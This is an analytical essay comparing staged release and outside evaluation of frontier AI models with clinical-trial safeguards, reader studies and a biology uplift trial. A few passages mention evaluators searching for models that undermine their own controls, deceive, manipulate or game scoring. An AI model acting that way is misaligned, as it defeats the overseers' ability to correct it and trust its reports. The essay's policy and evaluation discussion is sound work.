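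Glasswing did reveal something about the last term. A model that helps defenders find 10,000 serious flaws could presumably help attackers find them too. To learn how often the safeguards fail, Anthropic needed people trying to break them, so for the decision on general release, the bug bounty and the British institute's tests matter more than two months of use by security teams.

Drug trials also begin with an unrepresentative sample, the healthy volunteers in Phase I. But Phase III tests the drug in patients much more like those who will eventually take it, and Anthropic's sequence has no equivalent stage. A developer could fill part of the gap by giving a new model first to a small random share of ordinary accounts and watching them closely, as software companies often do with updates. This would show how ordinary people use the model and which safeguards annoy them, but it would be weak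 evidence about misuse that occurs once in a million accounts.

The risks also fall on different people. A volunteer in a drug trial accepts some danger for the benefit of later patients, and that consent is much of what makes the trial ethical. A Glasswing partner got an advantage, and if the model had leaked or misbehaved, the victims would have included companies and households that had never heard of the programme. The partners' consent does little to justify exposing those outsiders to risk.

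### Who may stop a trial

Someone has to review a trial's results while it is still running, and it shouldn't be the company paying for the trial. Large trials with serious outcomes therefore often have an independent data monitoring committee, usually a few clinicians and a statistician with no financial stake in the result. The committee sees how patients in each group are doing while the company and the treating doctors remain blinded. A charter written before the trial starts sets out when the committee will meet and what would lead it to recommend stopping.

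Checking a trial's data repeatedly raises the risk of a false finding. If two treatments are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. With five looks at the growing data, the chance that at least one of them does so rises to about 14%. Committees therefore demand much stronger evidence early on. In a common five-look scheme devised by O'Brien and Fleming, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equal) must fall below about 0.000005 at the first look, but only below about 0.04 at the last. Many committees will accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

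The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, shows what such a committee can do. Doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, on the sensible theory that these beats led to sudden death. The trial compared the drugs with a placebo. In April 1989 its monitoring board recommended stopping two of them, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo.

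The committee can usually only advise the sponsor, which decides whether to end the trial. Sponsors nearly always follow the advice, because one that continued against it would have to explain itself to ethics boards and later to the regulator whose approval it needs. An adviser can therefore be effective when somebody with a veto will eventually read the advice.

### Evaluators inside the companies

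AI companies began to give outsiders access in the autumn of 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now had "employee-like access".

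Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

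METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. Anthropic's reason was that the information might help other developers move faster, which may well be true. Readers still have to take METR's word for a good part of the argument, much as the public has to trust a monitoring committee during a trial, although a trial's results are normally published at the end.

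In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR and Anthropic interpreted much of the same private data differently, and nearly four months passed before the public heard about the disagreement. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to publish the disagreement, but METR had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

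OpenAI chose narrower access for more organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for publication to wait. Two of the four gave details of their work:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a four-month project for six people. They are looking for signs that a model tries to undermine its own controls, or those of its successors, during training, testing or use inside the company. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under.
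- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described six weeks on site, reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and gaming of the scoring. This is like checking how the lung tool's makers found their 400 cancers, and it could be very valuable, since a poor test can produce a reassuring result for years.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the assessors well chosen. He seems right both to welcome the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, and to conclude that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

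These evaluators are in a weaker position than a data monitoring committee, even where their access is excellent. The committee sees results that the sponsor can't, while an evaluator at an AI company learns what the company already knows. No charter lists the findings that would stop a release, and no regulator is waiting for the report. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the government examiners who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank examiners matter only because serious government penalties back them up.

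Embedded evaluators do have one advantage over a test just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst failures can happen while the company is still using the model privately. Its example, a break-in at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, arose much earlier in development. This is a second reason, besides the risk of theft, to put a gate before deployment.

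### The government's thirty days

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the federal government a role in staged release but no veto. Agencies first develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

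Every part of the developer's role is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence or permit for new models. The order is limited to cybersecurity, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus. The tests are classified, so outsiders can't see the threshold, and nothing has to happen when a model exceeds it.

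People argued more about how long the government would have access than about its lack of a veto. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, noted that Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier, over concerns about stifling innovation. That draft allowed 90 days of access. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so it did not have to exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the signing. However, Anthropic was already consulting the government about who should get Mythos 5.

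Voluntary access may become mandatory. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised clients that the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight, and that developers should consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release plans.

### Proposals for a veto, and a company's own brakes

That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a veto over model releases in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted mandatory technical testing. In a passage that a reader quoted on Hacker News, he wrote that the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 would not have given the evaluator the power to block a release.

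Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The government could block a model's training, internal use or sale if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wanted a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they would not be arbitrary or secret.

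He also described what Anthropic was doing without a law. News reports sometimes ran these measures together, but they act at different points:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no incident had prompted this and that the company would wait longer if necessary.
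- It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).
- It had held back the full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it improved monitoring and controls.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help make future ones more capable.

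The paused releases are probably the best evidence that a company's own checks can stop a release. Anthropic held back products it could have sold because it decided their safeguards fell below its standard. However, Anthropic set that standard itself and has given outsiders no number for judging when the pause should end.

The pretraining delay may slow dangerous capabilities very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would put them off by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The estimate uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. If the company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, Lifland estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by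 about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These forecasts are very uncertain, and slowing capabilities was not the main purpose of the six-week delay. Better protection against theft of the weights would be worth having even if the next model arrived no later.

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Results by group while the trial runs | Recommend stopping, with a regulator behind it |
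| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk assessors see | Publish, with some redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Publish, with redactions and possible delays |
| Executive Order 14409 | A covered model, for up to 30 days | Advise the developer and help choose partners |
| Amodei's proposed law | Results of mandatory tests, and internal practice | Block training, internal use or release |

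### Should the gate be binding?

Companies have strong reasons to approve wider release of their own models. Amodei himself warned in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf agreed and concluded that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. He pointed out that Amodei's worry led him to write the essay but not to postpone Anthropic's public share sale. The sale went ahead in November and raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Having new shareholders may make it harder for a company to hold back a finished model.

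Even a conscientious company can do only so much alone. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he put their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. If only the careful company waits, customers can move to a less careful one. A rule that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage, at least among companies that one country can regulate.

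Amodei wants the courts to keep holding developers fully liable for the damage they cause, but doesn't think liability is enough on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Liability comes after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company could pay.

The first argument against a binding gate is that it would be hard to run well, because regulators would have to decide whether a risk was unacceptable when there is little agreement on how to measure it. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls to be unavoidable given the state of the science, but still prefers giving the decision to a government over trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products. The dispute about Anthropic's early-warning threshold supports his expectation. If METR and Anthropic can't agree even with months of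 private data, an agency with a deadline will sometimes block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Of Carpenter and Ezell's conditions, the one frontier models meet least well is that experts already know most of what might go wrong.

Others suspect that large companies want the gate because it would keep smaller ones out. The Hacker News reader who quoted Amodei's June essay called it propaganda for regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a post on a programmer's blog, accused him of wanting to restrict models with downloadable weights. The suspicion is fair, because tests and paperwork cost a company with $81 billion in new money relatively little. A developer that publishes its weights would also fail any requirement that a release be reversible. Setting the threshold by a model's abilities, as the executive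 order does, would at least spare small developers whose models are far from the frontier.

The same blog post makes a sharper complaint about staged access as it already exists, which is that Anthropic restricts what the public can do with its models in biology while hiring its own biologists. Anthropic's June announcement supports this. Most biology and chemistry questions sent to Fable 5 went to the older model, while Anthropic's scientists were using Mythos 5 to design proteins and following up promising candidates for nine of 14 drug targets. The safety reason may be sincere, but a company that decides who gets the unrestricted version is also deciding who can compete with it, and that is a good argument for giving someone else a say in who gets access.

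Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warned that companies that depend on frontier models could have to wait for new abilities because of the government's review. They describe the review as coming before public release, but the order's text puts it earlier, before trusted partners get access, which is where a delay does the most harm. If the first Glasswing partners had received Mythos Preview 30 days later, they would presumably have found their 10,000 serious flaws about a month later, and those flaws would have stayed open to attack for longer.

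Waiting before general release harms defenders much less, because they already have the model and can use the time to fix the flaws they find with it. Delay is therefore a strong objection to a slow decision on the first vetted users, but a fairly weak objection to a binding decision on everyone else. The compromise is riskier for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can undo their general release.

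## Reader studies and trials of people using a model

Anthropic's staged release of Mythos never compared similar people working with and without the model. Makers of imaging AI can make that comparison in a reader study, before any patient is at risk. The nearest equivalent for frontier models is the uplift trial, which measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on tasks, including dangerous ones. Both kinds of experiment test a person and a program together, and the pair often does much worse than tests of the program alone suggest.

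### Running a reader study

The makers of the mammogram program that scores exams from 1 to 100 might test whether radiologists judge exams better when they can see the score. They would recruit ten radiologists, collect 200 stored exams with known diagnoses, and have every radiologist read every exam twice, once with the program and once without. Statisticians call this a multi-reader, multi-case design. Each radiologist serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between radiologists largely cancel out.

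The team must choose the mix of exams before the reading starts. At a screening clinic where one woman in 200 has cancer, finding 100 cancers would take 20,000 exams, and each radiologist would have to read them all twice. The team therefore adds cancers, as the lung tool's makers did, until half the exams in the set show cancer. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, used the same proportion, with 500 exams and 17 radiologists. According to the Digital Medicine Society, the FDA encourages companies to fix their hypotheses, endpoints and statistical methods in advance.

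Each radiologist reads half the exams with the program and half without, then reads them all again with the conditions swapped. The two rounds are separated by a washout period, often four weeks or more, so that the radiologist is less likely to remember the exams. In some studies there is no wait, and the radiologist records an opinion, switches the program on and immediately records another. This is cheaper, but a radiologist who knows the program is about to help may look less carefully the first time.

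For each exam, the radiologist gives a suspicion rating from 1 to 5. One radiologist's ratings without the program might produce these invented results:

| Ratings that count as suspicious | Cancers caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 50 | 2 |
| 4 and above | 75 | 10 |
| 3 and above | 85 | 25 |
| 2 and above | 95 | 55 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins the points on a plot of cancers caught against false alarms. The area under this curve (AUC) is 0.88 here. If the same radiologist scores 0.91 with the program, the improvement is 0.03. The study's main result is the average improvement across all ten radiologists.

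The curve helps to separate better judgement from greater caution. This radiologist could catch ten more cancers by recalling every woman rated 3 as well as those rated 4 or 5, without getting any better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested an earlier generation of software in a laboratory study. Its 19 radiologists read 120 exams, including 31 from women whose screening had seemed normal but who were found to have cancer before their next one. With the software, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but their false alarm rate also rose, from 17% to 24%. If we fit the simplest standard ROC curve to each pair of figures, the area is about 0.64 both with and without the software, so the software may have done little more than led radiologists to recall more women.

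### Why more readers cannot make up for too few cases

Ten other radiologists, or 200 other exams, would have given a somewhat different average. Obuchowski and Rockette devised a widely used method that allows for both kinds of luck. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, set out the method for studies that compare two conditions. It implies that the variance of the difference between the two average AUCs is

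Var = (2/r) × [σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

where r is the number of readers. The other terms are easier to follow with real numbers. Those below come from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta, the body's main artery, on two kinds of MRI scan. Of the 114 patients, 45 had a tear. There was no AI involved, but the arithmetic is the same for a tool switched on and off. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating*, give the values.

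| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ²TR | How much the true difference between conditions varies from reader to reader | 0.000208 |
| σ²ε | Error in one reader's AUC, from the choice of patients and the reader's own inconsistency | 0.000788 |
| Cov₁ | Error that one reader's two AUCs share | 0.000341 |
| Cov₂ | Error that two readers share in the same condition | 0.000339 |
| Cov₃ | Error that two readers share across different conditions | 0.000236 |

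For a single reader, the variance of the difference is twice σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov₁. The subtraction is the reward for having the same person read the same patients in both conditions, because an error common to both drops out when we take the difference. Averaging over r readers would divide this variance by r if their errors were independent. They aren't, since everybody reads the same patients. We can rearrange the formula to show the effect:

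Var = (2/r) × (σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov₁ − Cov₂ + Cov₃) + 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃)

Adding readers shrinks the terms divided by r but does not change 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃). If several of the 45 torn aortas happened to show up unusually well on one kind of scan, all five radiologists would do well on those patients. A hundred more radiologists would too, so adding them would not average out the effect of which patients were in the sample.

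With five readers, the variance is 0.4 × 0.000552 + 0.000206, or about 0.000427. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.021, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated difference. The same calculation for other designs gives:

| Readers | Patients | Total readings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 114 | 1,140 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 114 | 4,560 | 0.016 |
| Unlimited | 114 | Unlimited | 0.014 |
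| 5 | 228 | 2,280 | 0.016 |

Doubling the number of patients narrows the margin of error as much as quadrupling the number of readers, and it takes half as many readings. However many radiologists took part, a study of 114 patients would have a margin of error of at least about 0.028 either way, too wide to detect an improvement of 0.02.

A study can also have too few readers. Hillis and Schartz calculate that, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, a study like this one needs 134 patients with eight readers, 170 with six and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients wouldn't be enough, because a tool may help some radiologists far more than others, and three readers provide very little information about how much the benefit varies. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any study meant to support conclusions about radiologists in general. If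 the team wanted a conclusion only about its own five radiologists, it would need 126 patients instead of 213. Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers too often publish studies without stating whether their conclusions apply to radiologists in general or only to those in the study.

### From the reading room to the clinic

A precise result from a reader study may still not hold in the clinic. Half the exams in the invented study show cancer, compared with one in 200 at ordinary screening. This proportion doesn't directly affect sensitivity and specificity, but it may change how radiologists read the exams. A program that is right about eight in nine of the exams it flags in the study would be right about only one in 26 in the clinic. Radiologists there would soon have good reason to doubt the flags they had trusted during the study, and might then dismiss one of the few correct ones.

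The readers also know that their answers won't affect any patient's care. The patients were diagnosed long ago, so a false alarm won't lead to a biopsy, and a missed cancer won't lead to a death or a lawsuit. It is hard to say how this affects the results, since some readers will guess more freely and others will try to impress. Radiologists who expect their answers to be marked may also concentrate harder than they do during routine work, when they are interrupted and the software might lead them to look less carefully.

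Some of these conditions, such as a quiet room or a flattering choice of patients, affect readings with and without the tool alike, so much of their effect should cancel out when the two are compared. But anything that changes how people use the tool, such as how often its warnings are right, won't cancel out. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment*, which advises companies on studies of this kind of software, includes an appendix on possible sources of bias. Good design can reduce some of these biases, but a study that uses stored images can't recreate a working clinic.

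### Computer-aided detection in mammography

American radiologists learned this on a large scale with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998. The early evidence for it came from laboratory studies of how well the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

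Even after CAD was approved, radiologists rarely used it until Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002. They used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, but by 2008 they were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year.

In April 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis published a large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in routine practice. The team linked 429,345 mammograms, from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states, to cancer registries. Seven of the facilities had started using CAD between 1998 and 2002. Afterward, they recalled more healthy women and their biopsy rate rose by about 20%, but they found almost the same number of cancers per thousand women. Fenton's team estimated that finding one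 extra cancer with CAD meant recalling about 157 women and doing biopsies on 15 of them.

The study measured false alarms much better than missed cancers. After CAD arrived, the seven facilities read mammograms from only 156 women with cancer, so the rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0% could easily have been chance. A favourable study by Gromet's group soon followed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported that the group had found higher sensitivity for a single reader using CAD, with only a small increase in recalls.

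A randomised trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using CAD with two readers, so it did not settle the argument. Gromet said that most practices couldn't afford two readers. They needed to know whether one radiologist does better with CAD than without it.

Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD) to 129,807 that they read without it, from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists worked at 66 facilities, and 3,159 of the women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening.

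| | Fenton's team, before CAD | Fenton's team, after CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

CAD made no useful difference on any of these measures in the larger study. It didn't increase false alarms either, so the extra recalls that Fenton's team saw may have been due to early use or older equipment. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit.

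The 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without had a lower sensitivity with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). They may have relied on the software to tell them where to look. The paper cites an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible abnormalities when CAD had failed to mark them. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about their own result because it comes from a subgroup. Another reason for caution is that the typical radiologist in this subgroup used CAD for 93% of exams, and the remaining 7% may have come from unusual sites or periods.

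Neither study assigned CAD at random, so differences between clinics could have hidden a small benefit, though a large one is very unlikely. Lehman and colleagues work through the most optimistic case, in which CAD raises sensitivity by a fifth and so finds about one extra cancer per thousand women. The radiologist would have to recognise that one useful mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A laboratory study that counts how many cancers the software marks can't measure how well radiologists recognise the useful marks.

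In a 2015 commentary that MDedge published in adapted form, Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare coverage of CAD. He also wanted society to hold back broad investment in new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they work in practice. He was right about Medicare, but the general rule runs into a practical difficulty. His own team had estimated that a proper test of CAD's effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. No company could do that before selling anything. Medicare could have paid for CAD at a random selection of clinics first, and extended the payment only if those clinics found more cancers. (CAD's failure doesn't condemn its successors: in MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, radiologists found more cancers with modern AI.)

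A developer that first released a new frontier model to a random share of users would get a comparison group in the same way, at little extra cost, if someone had decided beforehand what to measure.

### Chatbots and medical decisions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran an experiment much like a reader study on members of the public. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

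Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time.

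People using a model did much worse than the model alone. They were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the transcripts, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

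Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper alternatives to recruiting 1,298 people. They scored the models on medical exam benchmark questions matched to the scenarios, and found that scores could be above 80% even when results with human participants were below 20%. They also replaced the participants with other language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult to diagnose.

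The study also has the weaknesses of a reader study. The participants weren't ill, were paid £2.25, and faced no harm if they chose wrongly. A real patient might describe a headache more fully, or might panic. The experiment also had many readers (1,298 people) but very few cases (ten scenarios), so the result could be quite different for ten other illnesses. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions and accept that rare ones might give different results.

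The experiment took place in the autumn of 2024, and today's chatbots are far more capable. A model that asked about missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation could close much of the gap. Another trial would be needed to find out whether newer models do so, because better exam scores wouldn't show it.

People trained in a subject may still not use a model well. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians did not reason significantly better with a language model than with their usual resources, although the model did well alone. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for chest X-rays, in which radiologists did no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

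### Novices in a laboratory

When an uplift trial tests a dangerous ability, the developer hopes it will show little or no improvement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind involving real laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025. The concern was that AI might help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, so the participants worked on harmless tasks that require similar skills.

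The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet only. Everyone could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and worked without help from staff. The staff who scored the work didn't know which group it came from. The main endpoint, which Active Site had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

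Four people with the models succeeded (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This null result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because they might have cut people's chances by about three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

The trial was less informative than planned because the work was so difficult. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. With so few successes, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. A company deciding whether to release a model should therefore give more weight to the upper end of the confidence interval than to the trial's failure to find a difference. Even a trial in which nobody succeeded would not rule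 out all risk.

Other results suggest that the models did help somewhat:

- On one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, against 55.3% without. The difference just missed the usual standard for significance.
- Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures for that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, which did meet the standard.
- The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the model group had got that far.
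- A statistical model that combined all the tasks put the improvement on a typical one at 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main endpoint.

Together, these findings make a modest benefit more likely than none. A developer that looked only at the main endpoint would have missed the signs of partial progress, which could matter a great deal if a determined person had a year instead of eight weeks.

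As in the chatbot study, the results seem to have depended largely on how people used the models. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing something useful.

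The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. Funders had no authority over the design. Scoring was blind and the trial was registered in advance, so it is hard to see how they could have biased the result.

### Experts, later models and models that work alone

These experiments show that the reader study method also works for frontier models. A team can choose a task, randomly give some people the model, score the results blind and compare them with the results of people using ordinary tools. Each comparison applies to one task and one kind of user, which covers most of the intended use of the mammogram program but very little of the use of a model that anyone can ask about anything. Active Site's participants put in more than 22,000 hours for one such comparison, and testing five dangerous tasks at three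 levels of expertise would require 15.

Uplift trials also need more participants than reader studies to reach the same statistical power. A radiologist can forget a mammogram in a month and then read it again in the other condition. What a novice learns about laboratory work would carry over from one condition to the other, so an uplift trial needs different people in each group. In an MRI example from Hillis and Schartz, eight radiologists who read in both conditions provide as much power as 20 who each read in only one, with almost the same number of patients.

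Active Site's null result does not show what people with training could do. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more out of the same models, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. But experts also need less help. The greatest uplift could be for people in between, such as a graduate student with good laboratory skills who has never tried this kind of work. The trial of 50 physicians is a reason not to assume so, although diagnosing a written case is very different from weeks of troubleshooting. Neither trial can substitute for one of skilled biologists.

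Later models are harder to assess because the trial takes so long. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By June, Anthropic's scientists were using Mythos 5 to design proteins. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and they are right, because both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. An eight-week trial could have fitted into the nine weeks between the announcement of Glasswing and the release of Fable 5 only if Anthropic had recruited the participants beforehand and analysed the results within a week.

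Old trials could still inform a gate if interpreted with care. If novices using last year's model showed a clear and dangerous improvement, the developer would have good reason to expect at least as much from this year's. If they showed none, the developer would need a new trial, or other evidence that the new model was no better at the task. The new model's score when it works alone is a useful warning of what people might achieve with it once they learn to use it well or the developer improves the interface. The gap between that score and users' current results is a poor safeguard, because developers have a strong commercial incentive to close it.

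For some tasks there may be no user to study. A person still has to do the physical work in a laboratory, but a model that can find and exploit software flaws may need a person only to give it a target. In that case, an uplift trial with novices who use the model poorly would badly underestimate the danger, and the developer would have to test what the model can do by itself.

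## Randomised trials with the endpoint fixed in advance

Reader studies and uplift trials end when the participants finish the task. To measure a product's effects on people over the following months or years, researchers can give it to a random part of the population it will affect and count an outcome they chose before seeing any data. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for AI in breast screening, with more than 100,000 women. Its registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), appeared three days before the first woman joined and specified the main endpoint and the result that would count as success.

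The endpoint was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening exam, or within two years of the last one. Cancers found at screening are quicker to count, but a rise in their number is ambiguous because some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have caused trouble. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis, and fewer of them would be a better sign that screening was working.

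### Dividing the women after the X-ray

Women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden learned about the trial from their invitation letters and text-message reminders, which linked to a website with details. They could opt out when they arrived. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority had waived written consent. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

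Because so few women refused, the women in the trial were almost exactly those who would get the software later. Anthropic couldn't say the same of its Glasswing partners. Requiring a signed form would have put some women off, and they would probably have differed from those who stayed. The drawback is that some women must have taken part without noticing, although it could affect their care. Most women in the AI group had their exam read by one radiologist instead of two.

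A computer assigned each exam to a group only after the radiographer had taken the images, so the radiographer couldn't take more care over one group. Nor could anyone choose the group with two readers for a patient they were worried about. The radiologists, however, knew which group each exam belonged to. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's exams to read.

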